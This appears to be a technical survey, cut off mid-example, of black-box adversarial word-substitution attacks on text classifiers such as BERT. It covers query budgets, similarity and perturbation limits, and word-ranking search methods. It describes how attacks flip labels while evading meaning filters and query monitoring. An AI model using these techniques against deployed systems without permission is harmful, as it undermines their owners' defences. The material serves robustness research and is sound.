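# Black-box adversarial examples for text and graph classifiers under similarity constraints and small query budgets

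## Adversarial examples, queries and budgets

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four topics for a news item. An adversarial example is a text altered so that the classifier gives it a different label, although the correct label stays the same. Researchers make such texts to measure robustness, since a classifier that labels nine in ten ordinary reviews correctly may fail on most of them once synonyms replace a few words. In a black-box attack, the tester sees only the classifier's outputs. The altered text must keep its meaning, and the tester can make only a limited number of queries, from a few dozen to a few thousand per text. The same method works on graphs such as citation networks and molecules, where the tester adds or removes links instead of replacing words.

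The idea of adversarial examples comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described these changes in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The approach does not carry over directly to text, because a word can't be shifted by a tiny amount as a pixel can, and a reader can see any word that has changed.

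Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, replaced words with near-synonyms. In one example, a classifier labelled a scathing film review negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack made five changes in about 40 words, turning "terrible" into "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" into "regarded" and "kids" into "youngsters". The classifier then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, though it still read as clearly negative.

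### The formal problem

A black-box tester does not know the classifier's architecture, parameters or training data, and so cannot compute gradients, the derivatives that show how the output responds to each part of the input. The tester can send the classifier a text and read the output, which counts as one query. The tester also has test texts with their correct labels, lists of synonyms, and models for comparing texts, all of which can be used without querying the classifier.

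Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, state the task as a search for an altered text x′ that meets four conditions:

f(x′) ≠ y,  Sim(x, x′) ≥ τ,  Pert(x, x′) ≤ ρ,  Q ≤ B

Here x is the original text, a sequence of n words, and y is its correct label. The tested classifier is f, so f(x′) is the label it returns for the altered text x′. Sim is a similarity score, usually based on the angle between the vectors that a sentence encoder produces for the two texts. The threshold τ (tau) is the lowest similarity the tester accepts. Pert is the perturbation rate, the share of the n words that differ between x and x′, and ρ (rho) is its upper limit. Q is the number of queries spent on this text, and B is the query budget. Chen and colleagues set τ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and B = 1,000. They attack only texts with f(x) = y, because the classifier already mislabels the others.

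None of the four conditions checks that y is still the correct label of x′. Similarity and perturbation rate are proxies for this, and they can fail. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) gives an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the second says that a 90-minute trip could reach them. The attack changed "ski" to "skating" in the second sentence, and the classifier's output changed from "entailment" to "neutral". The paper lists this as a success, but "neutral" seems to be the correct label, because a claim about skating resorts does not follow from a sentence about ski resorts.

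Many papers study a variant of this problem with no τ or ρ. Their attacks accept any altered text that flips the label, then spend the remaining queries making it as similar to the original as possible. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. In its tests on short film reviews, the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model that many studies adapt to classification, fell to 1.0% under every attack compared, because all the attacks began with the same random replacement step. The attacks differed only in the quality of the resulting texts, and the best one still changed 11.9% of the words on average. With ρ = 0.1, some of those successes, probably a large share, would count as failures. Readers therefore need to know which of the four limits applied in order to interpret a success rate.

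### What a reply tells the tester

Classifiers differ in how much they return for each query. With score feedback, or the soft-label setting, the classifier returns a probability for every label. Some attacks use the logit, the raw number that the classifier converts into a probability. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) guide their search with it in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. With label-only feedback, or the hard-label setting, the classifier returns only the top label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) introduced a middle case for images, in which the classifier returns the top label and its probability. On a task with two labels, this is equivalent to full scores because the two probabilities sum to one.

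A three-word review from Maheshwary and colleagues shows the difference. BERT labelled "Highly watchable stuff" positive, but labelled it negative when "Exceedingly" replaced "Highly". The probabilities below and the three queries in the middle are invented for illustration.

| Text sent | Reply with scores | Label-only reply |
|---|---|---|
| Highly watchable stuff | positive 0.83, negative 0.17 | positive |
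| watchable stuff | positive 0.61, negative 0.39 | positive |
| Highly watchable | positive 0.80, negative 0.20 | positive |
| Extremely watchable stuff | positive 0.78, negative 0.22 | positive |
| Exceedingly watchable stuff | positive 0.42, negative 0.58 | negative |

With scores, the second and third queries already show where to work. Deleting "Highly" costs the positive label 0.22, while deleting "stuff" costs it 0.03. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built their attack TextFooler on this measurement: delete each word in turn, record the drop, and attack the words with the largest drops first. The fourth query fails to flip the label, but the score has moved in the right direction. A tester with label-only feedback gets the same answer four times and learns neither which word matters nor whether "Extremely" was a step forward. Only the fifth reply is news.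 (One changed word in three is a perturbation rate of 33%, so with ρ = 0.1 this example would not count at all.)

Maheshwary and colleagues (2021) describe their work as the first to explore the label-only setting for text. The usual argument for that setting is practical. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *LBA* that most commercial interfaces do not provide confidence scores.

### The size of the search

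Suppose a tester may replace 8 words in a review, and each has 50 candidate synonyms, the number that Jin and colleagues and several later papers start from. Each position then has 51 options, counting the original word, so there are 51⁸ possible versions of the review, or about 4.6 × 10¹³. A tester with a budget of 100 queries can send only 100 of them to the classifier.

The limit on changed words greatly reduces the number of possible versions. If the review is 20 words long and ρ = 0.1, at most 2 words may change. That leaves 8 × 50 = 400 versions with one change and 28 × 50² = 70,000 with two, since there are 28 ways to pick 2 positions out of 8. The total of 70,400 is still about 700 times the budget, and the one-word changes alone are four times the budget. The similarity threshold removes more versions without using any queries, because the sentence encoder runs on the tester's machine.

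The difficulty of the search also depends on how many of the remaining versions flip the label. If a share p of them do, 100 random picks find at least one with probability of about 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That is 63% when one version in a hundred works and under 10% when one in a thousand does. A clever search is more useful on the second kind of text, because random picking already does fairly well on the first, and a published attack should have to outperform random picking there.

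### Success rate and perturbation rate

The attack success rate is the share of texts the classifier originally labels correctly for which the attack finds an x′ within all its limits. The average perturbation rate includes only successful attacks. As an example, we use five invented reviews, set ρ = 0.1 and B = 100, and assume that every altered text passes the similarity threshold.

| Review | Words | Label before attack | Result within 100 queries | Perturbation rate | Counts as |
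|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | correct | flipped, 2 words changed | 10% | success |
| B | 20 | correct | flipped, 1 word changed | 5% | success |
| C | 12 | correct | flipped, 3 words changed | 25% | failure |
| D | 25 | correct | no flip | none | failure |
| E | 18 | wrong | no attack | none | left out |

The classifier labeled four of the five reviews correctly before the attacks, and two attacks succeeded, so the success rate is 2/4 = 50%. The average perturbation rate is (10% + 5%)/2 = 7.5%. Both numbers depend on the counting rules. If ρ were ignored, review C would also count as a success, raising the success rate to 75% and the average perturbation rate to 13.3%. Applying ρ but dividing by all five reviews would give a success rate of 40%.

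Older papers often give accuracy before and after the attack instead. In the toy set, accuracy falls from 80% to 40% because the classifier still labels C and D correctly, so the success rate is (80 − 40)/80 = 50%. Jin and colleagues lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, which by the same calculation is a success rate of about 87%.

Perturbation rate is easy to misread because a weaker attack can change fewer words. Chen and colleagues tested their method against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model on questions from Yahoo. The full method succeeded on 56.5% of texts and changed 4.4% of the words, while a reduced version succeeded on 27.3% and changed 3.4%. They attribute the lower perturbation rate to the weaker version succeeding mainly on texts whose classification was easy to change, where changing a few words is enough.

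A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Review D may have an adversarial version that the attack did not find in 100 queries, so the success rate is a lower bound on the share of texts that are vulnerable under the chosen limits.

### The datasets

Six public datasets appear throughout this literature. The last column gives the number of words an attack may change in a text of average length when ρ = 0.1.

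| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Average words | Changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | single sentences from film reviews | 2 | 18–20 | 1–2 |
| SST-2 | short passages from film reviews | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| AG News | news titles with descriptions | 4 | 43 | 4 |
| Yahoo | questions with their top answers | 10 | 150–151 | 15 |
| Yelp | customer reviews | 2 | 133–152 | 13–15 |
| IMDB | full film reviews | 2 | 215 | 21 |

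The lengths come from Jin and colleagues, Maheshwary and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, whose figures for MR and Yelp differ slightly. The zero for SST-2 is odd because Chen and colleagues report success rates of up to 52.3% on this dataset, although changing one word in eight (12.5%) would exceed their limit. Those successes must come from texts of ten words or more. The average of 8 probably reflects the training data, which include many short phrases cut from longer sentences.

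Most studies attack 1,000 test texts per dataset, and some attack 500. Several also use the entailment datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, where texts average only 8 to 11 words, so replacing one word changes roughly a tenth of the text.

### Why budgets are small

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a study of images, defines the query budget as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as unsuccessful, and treats budgets below 1,000 as severely limited. In 2022, Ye and colleagues brought an explicit budget to label-only attacks on text and called their limit of 1,000 queries relatively tight. Recent budgets are much smaller. Liang, Xiao and colleagues allow 100 queries in the main comparison in *PivotAttack* (2026), and Guo and colleagues allow as few as 50 on MR.

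The budget can matter more than the choice of attack. When Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on MR, it succeeded on 13.7% of texts with 50 queries, 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. Long texts need more queries. With 100 queries and label-only feedback, the attack of Liang and colleagues changed BERT's prediction on 47.5% of MR texts but only 9.7% of Yelp texts. The same attack reached 39.7% on Yahoo, whose texts are about as long as Yelp's, so length is not the only factor. BERT is less accurate on Yahoo (79.1% against 96.5% on Yelp, in the tests of Maheshwary and colleagues), so more of its correct predictions there are probably near the decision boundary.

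A tester has three practical reasons to keep B small. The first is price. Testing one attack on one classifier with 1,000 texts and 1,000 queries per text can take a million queries, and comparing eight attacks can take eight million. In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the commercial text services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, but cut the test to 100 reviews and 350 queries per review because the services offered only limited budgets.

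Another reason is that deployed systems usually limit the number of queries as a defence, as Ye and colleagues point out. At an assumed 60 queries a minute, a million queries across 1,000 texts would take more than eleven days, while a budget of 100 queries per text would take about 28 hours.

The last reason to keep the query budget small is detection. An attack sends many near-copies of one text, and Guo and colleagues warn that a mass of similar inputs can expose the sender. A tester who works with the owner's permission has no need to hide, but testing with a small budget still shows the owner how much an outsider could achieve before query monitoring cut the attack off.

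## Choosing the allowed word changes and the similarity threshold

The tester decides which altered texts to accept before sending any queries, because almost all of the checks, including the similarity threshold, use no queries. If these checks rejected nine in ten of the 400 one-word changes in the earlier example, the tester could try all the rest with 40 queries.

Liu and colleagues count similarity calculations separately from classifier queries. Their attack uses similarity scores alone to estimate which way to move a word's vector, and queries the classifier only about the replacements suggested by that estimate. Similarity filters can still raise the number of queries indirectly. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on MR, it used 166 queries per text with its sentence-similarity filter and 131 without it. The filter probably rejected some changes that would have flipped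 the label early, so the search continued.

### Sources of replacement words

Many attacks build their candidate sets from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which a word appears, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Antonyms also share contexts, since a hotel can be expensive or inexpensive. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attack that used this list would reverse the meaning of many texts and still count them as successes.

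Counter-fitting adjusts existing vectors to correct this. It starts from a list A of antonym pairs and a list S of synonym pairs, and moves the vectors to reduce this cost:

Σ_A max(0, 1 − d′(u, w)) + Σ_S d′(u, w) + Σ_N max(0, d′(i, j) − d(i, j))

The distance d between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and d′ is the same distance after the adjustment. The sum over A pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles. Two antonyms with a cosine of 0.8, for example, have a distance of 0.2 and add 0.8 to the loss. The sum over S pulls synonyms together. The sum over N penalises increases in distance between pairs of words that were close neighbours in the original vectors. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

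The lists cover only part of the language. Mrkšić and colleagues had 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, so at least 66% of the words had no listed antonym. Some unlisted pairs still improved as their neighbours moved, but "groom" and "bride" remained too similar, as did "dinner" and "breakfast". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) identifies another weakness, which is that counter-fitting moves each pair together or apart without accounting for how the two words relate to the rest of the vocabulary.

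Jin and colleagues take the 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of a word and keep those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, report a threshold of 0.5 for the same attack, so published settings are worth checking against the code before reuse. Experiments give some support for the number 50. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, gave several attacks larger and larger candidate sets on AG News, and the classifier's accuracy hardly fell further beyond 50. They also warn that some of the 50 words may not be synonyms.

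Substitute words can also come from dictionaries instead of word vectors. WordNet groups English words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms. HowNet labels each word with sememes, which are minimal units of meaning. For example, "apple" has the sememes "fruit" and "computer", among others. Words that share a sememe become candidates to replace each other. This produces more candidates than WordNet does, but their meanings match less closely, because two fruits can share a sememe without being synonyms.

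*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses both dictionaries and looks up two-word phrases before single words. Replacing words one at a time can turn "New York" into "Fresh York" and "Primary School" into "Major School", while looking up "Primary School" as a phrase gives "Elementary School". The method can also replace a name with the most frequent name of the same type from texts with other labels. This can change which person or place a text is about, even if its topic stays the same.

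A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Its suggestions fit the sentence but may differ in meaning from the original word. If the last word of "the food was good" is hidden, "bad" fits as well as "good". Attacks that use these models therefore need a separate check on meaning.

A large language model can also rewrite the whole text. The new version may have a different length, so the tester can't count changes word by word and relies more on a similarity score. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model gave high similarity scores to many rewrites that kept only fragments of the original.

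### The filters and what they miss

**Part of speech.** This filter keeps a candidate w′ only if tag(w′) = tag(w), where the tag is the word's part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on). It would remove "afford" from the candidates for "expensive". It doesn't check meaning, so it allowed TextFooler to change "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". It also fails when a word has two possible tags. Jin and colleagues report that "a man with headphones is biking" became "a man with headphones is motorcycle", and point out that "biking" can be a noun or a verb.

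**Sentence similarity.** The usual score is the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors that a sentence encoder E produces for the two texts:

Sim(x, x′) = cos θ = E(x) · E(x′) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(x′)‖)

The most common encoder for measuring similarity is the Universal Sentence Encoder, which produces vectors of 512 numbers. Morris and colleagues report that its scores have a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs, compared with 0.865 for a version of BERT trained for the purpose. An attack tries many candidates and keeps those that pass the similarity threshold, so it tends to find the cases where the encoder is wrong. For example, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

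Similarity thresholds are hard to compare because papers use different scales. Some attacks use the angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, instead of cos θ. According to a comment in the code of TextAttack, a Python library of text attacks, TextFooler's own code left out the division by π and required 1 − θ to be at least 0.5. This allows angles up to 0.5 radians, so the same threshold can be written as 0.5, as an angular similarity of 0.841, or as a cosine of 0.878. Li and colleagues describe their threshold of 0.84 as a cosine, which would allow angles up to 0.57 radians.

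Similarity scores can differ between papers even when they name the same encoder. Liu and colleagues found that HQA-Attack changed 11.1% of the words in MR texts, with an average similarity of 0.74. When Guo and colleagues ran the same attack with a smaller query budget, it changed 14.4% of the words, but the average similarity was higher, at 0.87. The two groups probably used different versions of the encoder or different formulas, so the same threshold may be much stricter in one paper than in another.

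**Perturbation rate.** For texts of n words,

Pert(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ 1[wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ]

where the bracket equals 1 if the words at position i differ and 0 if they are the same. Every change counts equally, however large it is. In one example from Morris and colleagues, BERT changed its label for a film review when "film" became "films". That change costs exactly as much as replacing "good" with "bad".

**Perplexity.** This measures how surprising a text is to a language model, usually GPT-2:

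ppl(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 100 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. Since rare words and names also raise the score, a tester should compare the altered text with its own original and not with a fixed limit. Guo and colleagues use the ratio

(ppl(x′) − ppl(x)) / (ppl(x₀′) − ppl(x))

where x₀′ is the first adversarial text their attack found, and they cap the result at 2. A high value means a less fluent text, yet their printed formula adds it to the quality score, which is probably a sign error. Perplexity also says nothing about whether the meaning survived, since "the food was bad" is as fluent as "the food was good".

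**Grammar.** The usual rule is that the altered text x′ can't have more grammar errors than the original x, as counted by a program such as LanguageTool. Half of TextFooler's outputs broke this rule when LanguageTool counted the errors. Across 3,115 altered texts from two attacks, the number of plural words after "a" rose from 20 to 294, in phrases such as "a grates, lanky flick". A grammar checker can't detect a change in meaning if the sentence is still grammatical, and it has trouble with the MR dataset, whose text has no capital letters and has spaces around punctuation.

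Morris and colleagues measured how much each filter matters by removing one at a time from their strict version of TextFooler and rerunning the attack on BERT. The strict version required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and it allowed no new grammatical errors. They chose both thresholds from readers' ratings.

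| Filters in use | Success on MR | Success on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| no grammar check | 11.6% | 15.0% |
| no sentence similarity | 28.7% | 45.0% |
| no word similarity | 52.9% | 87.1% |

The limit on word similarity restricted the attack most, although papers usually emphasize sentence similarity more. On IMDB, with no strict limit on individual words, the attack still succeeded on 87.1% of texts at a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98.

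### One swapped word

One of TextFooler's successes shows how a bad change can pass most of these filters. An MR review calls a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT labelled the review negative with 83.9% confidence. After TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", BERT labelled it positive with 99.8% confidence.

| Filter | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | "just" is among the neighbours of "hardly" | passes |
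| Part of speech | both words are adverbs | passes |
| Sentence similarity | TextAttack's version skips texts under 15 words | no check |
| Perturbation rate, ρ = 0.1 | 1 of 8 words, or 12.5% | fails |
| Perturbation rate with punctuation | 1 of 10 tokens, or 10% | passes |
| Grammar | "yet just memorable" contains no error | passes |

Changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" turns a complaint into faint praise, because the first phrase means the film is easy to forget and the second means it is memorable, if only barely. "Ho-hum" still counts against the film, so a reader could argue for either label, and BERT's new answer is no longer clearly wrong. The strict version of TextFooler found no acceptable change for this review.

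The perturbation rate depends on how the program counts words. A program that splits the MR text at spaces counts the comma and the full stop as words, which lowers the rate to exactly 10%. For short texts, a tester should state the counting method.

### Why long texts pass more easily

A simple model shows why one changed word has little effect on the score of a long text. Suppose that the sentence vector is the sum of n word vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Replace k of the words, and let c be the cosine between each old word and its replacement. The two sums then have a dot product of (n − k) + kc and a squared length of n each, so

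Sim = 1 − (k/n)(1 − c)

If the new word is completely unrelated to the old one, c = 0. The table shows the resulting similarity for texts of different lengths, and how many unrelated replacements would still pass a threshold of 0.9.

| Text | Words | Similarity after one unrelated replacement | Unrelated replacements allowed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the review above | 8 | 0.875 | 0 |
| average MR text | 20 | 0.950 | 2 |
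| average AG News text | 43 | 0.977 | 4 |
| average Yelp text | 152 | 0.993 | 15 |
| average IMDB text | 215 | 0.995 | 21 |

In this model, a similarity threshold of 0.9 permits the same number of unrelated replacements as a perturbation limit of 10%. Real encoders are more sensitive to replacements because they take context into account. TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT on MR changed 16.7% of the words and had an average similarity of 0.65, whereas the similarity model would predict at least 0.83. Similarity is still strongly correlated with the share of words changed. Jin and colleagues fitted a straight line to the average scores on their classification datasets and obtained an R² of 0.94.

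Changing the same share of words seems to reduce similarity less in longer texts. In tests by Guo and colleagues, HQA-Attack changed about 14% of the words on both MR and IMDB, or about three words in an MR text and 30 in an IMDB text. The average similarity was 0.87 on MR and 0.90 on IMDB.

In one example, Yang and colleagues' attack replaced "New York" with "Empire State" in a news item of about 40 words on executive pay, and the classifier's label changed from business to science and technology. The similarity score was 0.9877, although "Empire State" is a nickname for New York State and the item came from New York City.

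Some attacks avoid this dilution by comparing only a window of words around the change. TextAttack's version of TextFooler uses a 15-word window. In the simple model, one unrelated replacement gives a similarity of 1 − 1/15 = 0.933 whether the full text has 20 words or 2,000, so the threshold is equally strict for every length.

This version also weakens the check by skipping texts shorter than the window, which exempts most entailment sentences and many film reviews. If the original code did something similar, that would help explain why removing the filter made little difference on the entailment dataset SNLI, where BERT's accuracy after the attack fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%. Jin and colleagues attribute the small drop in similarity scores there to the encoder being less sensitive on short texts.

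The check also compares each new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can accumulate. In the worst case, three steps of 0.5 radians within the same window add up to 1.5 radians, a cosine of only 0.07. Comparing every version with the original prevents this and uses no queries.

### Meaning, correct label and inconspicuousness

The altered text should keep its meaning, keep its correct label, and look unedited. A text can meet any one of these goals while failing the other two, but papers often treat them as a single goal.

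- **The meaning stays the same.** Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" in a modern passage keeps the meaning, but it can change the correct label, and a reader would notice the old-fashioned word.
- **The correct label stays the same.** A review praised a film's "clever bits" but found it "only partly satisfying" overall. TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", which makes little sense and is easy to spot. The overall verdict is still negative.
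- **The text looks normal.** Jin and colleagues describe an entailment example that starts from "a kid with red hat is running". Changing the second sentence from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" gives a perfectly ordinary sentence. It has a different meaning, though, and the correct label changes from entailment to neutral, because the kid might be a boy.

For measuring robustness, the most important requirement is that the correct label stays the same, and checking this takes human readers or a separate model. Preserving the meaning is usually a stricter requirement, and it is useful because a program can estimate it without knowing the task. Whether the text must also look normal depends on the use. One of the successes Chen and colleagues count is a review that begins "coldly are now two signs that", where the reviewer presumably wrote "there" instead of "coldly". It met their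 limits on similarity and word changes, but any careful reader would see that the sentence had been altered.

### Similarity as a threshold or as an objective

OASIS, the method of Chen and colleagues, sets a hard similarity threshold of 0.9. A text with a similarity of 0.89 counts as a failure even if it flips the label and changes few words.

HQA-Attack has no such limit and instead maximises similarity among the texts that flip the label:

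x* = argmax Sim(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

LBA, the attack of Guo and colleagues, has no lower limit on similarity either. It maximises a weighted sum, with 0.25 on similarity, 0.50 on reducing the perturbation rate, 0.15 on grammar and 0.10 on perplexity. A text that is less similar to the original can therefore score higher if it has fewer changed words.

Guo and colleagues gave five label-only attacks 50 queries per MR text against BERT, and all five had the same success rate of 90.7%. As in the TextHoaxer tests, the attacks shared a random start that decided whether they succeeded, so the success rate is a very poor measure of search quality. LBA changed 14.0% of the words on average, while the oldest attack changed 31.0%.

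The random starting texts can be very different from the originals. When Liu and colleagues attacked WordCNN, a small neural network, on MR, the starting texts differed from the originals in an average of 39.2% of their words and had an average similarity of 0.18. HQA-Attack improved these averages to 11.2% and 0.75.

A similarity threshold lowers the success rate and makes it more informative. Liu and colleagues ran HQA-Attack with 1,000 queries and no threshold, and Chen and colleagues later ran it with the same budget and their own limits. The figures in the middle column below are approximate because they combine post-attack accuracy from Liu and colleagues with pre-attack accuracy from Jin and colleagues.

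| Classifier and dataset | Success without limits | Success with similarity ≥ 0.9 and at most 10% of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| WordCNN, AG News | 98% | 58.9% |
| WordCNN, Yelp | 99% | 81.4% |
| WordLSTM, AG News | 94% | 42.2% |
| WordLSTM, Yelp | 97% | 81.4% |

The two groups may have trained their classifiers differently, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 or 50 points on AG News. With the limits in place, the attacks also no longer have the same success rate. On AG News with WordCNN, HQA-Attack succeeded on 58.9% of texts, TextHoaxer on 53.3%, and TextHacker, another label-only attack, on 43.3%.

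The threshold also changes which texts count toward the average similarity. Suppose an attack flips the label of four texts, with similarities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60. Without a threshold, it succeeds on all four, with an average similarity of 0.83. With a threshold of 0.9, it succeeds on two, and the average rises to 0.935 even though the texts are the same. Guo and colleagues deal with this problem by leaving attacks with much lower success rates out of their comparison of text quality.

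The similarity threshold can affect an attack's success rate far more than the choice of search method. On MR, Morris and colleagues found that with TextFooler's original filters, the success rate was 91.1% using TextFooler's search and 95.0% using the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues. With the strict filters, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%.

One remedy is to apply the same limits to every attack. The benchmark of Li and colleagues requires a similarity of 0.84, allows 50 synonyms per word, and limits changes to 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. Its query limit is 50 times the number of words in the text, or 2,200 queries for an average AG News text and 10,400 for an average IMDB text. A tester with a small budget could keep the limits on word changes but would need a much lower query limit.

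Because the filters use no queries, a tester who saves every label-flipping text can recalculate the success rate for several thresholds. These rates are lower bounds, since a search aimed at a particular threshold from the start might have found more texts that meet it.

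## Searching when the classifier returns scores

Most attacks that use score feedback rank the words by influence, then replace them in that order. TextFooler is the standard example, and most later methods for reducing the number of queries modify one of these two steps.

### Ranking and replacing

TextFooler ranks each word w by how far its deletion lowers the score of the correct label y:

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

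If deleting a word changes the label to z, Jin and colleagues also add the rise in z's score, which moves the word up the ranking. The attack then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

Next, TextFooler takes the highest-ranked word, collects up to 50 candidate replacements, applies the filters described in the previous section, and queries the classifier on every text that passes. If any of them flips the label, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word, without returning to words it has already tried.

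For a 20-word review, the ranking takes 20 queries, plus one for the original text. Each word tried can take up to 50 more, so the attack needs at most 71 queries if it succeeds after trying one word, 121 after two and 171 after three. If it tries all 20 words and fails, it could use 1,021.

The measured averages are lower than these limits suggest because the filters remove many candidates. The table is based on Guo and colleagues' averages for TextFooler and assumes one ranking query per word.

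| Dataset | Average words | Average queries | Left for replacement | Share spent on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 110 | 90 | 18% |
| AG News | 43 | 255 | 212 | 17% |
| Yelp | 152 | 406 | 254 | 37% |
| IMDB | 215 | 733 | 518 | 29% |

The last column sets a limit on how many queries a more efficient ranking can save. If the tester could get the same ranking without any queries, for example from word lists learned in advance on other models, the attack would still need about 82% of its queries on MR and 63% on Yelp. Reducing the total further would require a better order or fewer replacements to try.

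The table also helps explain why TextFooler does badly with small query budgets. With a budget of 50 queries on MR, it has 29 left after ranking the words, which may be too few to test every candidate replacement for a single word. On IMDB, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 40% of texts with 400 queries, 66% with 700 and 75% with 1,000.

### Is the ranking worth its queries?

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing it with random word selection, keeping the share of changed words the same. Random selection reduced BERT's accuracy on MR only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the ranked attack.

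Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, ran a similar comparison without fixing the number of changes. On Yelp, with synonyms from WordNet, random order succeeded on 53.9% of texts and deletion ranking on 54.3%. Random order used 118 queries per success, compared with 238 for ranking, but it changed 11.2% of the words instead of 9.4%. With the larger candidate sets from HowNet, however, ranking succeeded on 91.9% of texts and random order on 72.3%.

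Ranking therefore matters most when the tester limits the number of changed words. Without such a limit, a search in random order can make up for poor choices by changing more words. Yoo and colleagues also found that random order did better at the smallest query budgets, since it starts replacing words immediately.

### Grouping similar replacements

Deleting a word can change the score a lot even if replacing it with a synonym never does. PWWS, an attack from 2019, accounts for this by multiplying the effect of deleting a word by the largest drop in score that any of its synonyms causes. This requires querying every synonym of every word, which takes more than 1,500 queries for an average IMDB review.

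Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, reduce this cost with locality-sensitive hashing, a technique that puts similar vectors into the same group. For each word, the attack does the following:

1. It inserts every synonym and converts each resulting text into a vector with a sentence encoder.
2. It draws five random vectors and records, for each one, whether the text's vector lies on its positive or negative side. Texts with the same five answers share a bucket.
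3. It queries one random text from each bucket and takes the largest drop in the correct label's score.
4. It multiplies this drop by the word's weight in an attention model, a network that learns how much each word contributes to a label.

If 30 synonyms fall into four buckets, the attack needs four queries instead of 30. Two texts whose vectors are an angle θ apart share a bucket with probability (1 − θ/π)⁵. At 0.2 radians, a cosine of 0.98, this probability is 72%. The attack draws the buckets 15 times and uses the draw that produces the fewest. The attention model needs no queries to the tested classifier, but the tester has to train it. Maheshwary and colleagues trained theirs on Yelp reviews to attack IMDB classifiers, and vice versa.

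The hashing attack's reported average saving of 75% in queries combines four very different comparisons. The saving was about 99% against a particle swarm search, about two thirds against PWWS, and between 12% and 39% against TextFooler. With BERT on IMDB, TextFooler needed 1,130 queries and the hashing attack 750, with almost the same success rate. Ranking the words still takes at least one query for every word that has a usable synonym, so it can't use many fewer queries than ranking them by deleting one at a time. Any saving over TextFooler must therefore come mainly from the replacement step, probably because the new order reaches useful words sooner.

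When Maheshwary and colleagues ranked words by attention alone, the attack used 851 queries on IMDB, compared with 508 for random order. This is hard to explain, because neither ranking should need any queries and the attention version changed fewer words. The attention version may still have queried every synonym during ranking.

### Halving the text

*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) searches for influential words by deleting each half of the text in turn, keeping the half whose removal lowers the score more, and splitting that half again until one word remains. Each split takes two queries, so finding one word among n takes about 2 log₂ n queries.

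Suppose the classifier gives a positive score of 0.80 to this 20-word review: "The plot is familiar and the sets look cheap but the pace is hardly dull and the leads are charming." The review and the scores in the table are invented.

| Query | Deleted words | Positive score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the plot … cheap but | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| 2 | the pace … are charming | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 | the pace is hardly dull | 0.74 | 0.06 |
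| 4 | and the leads are charming | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 5 | and the leads | 0.79 | 0.01 |
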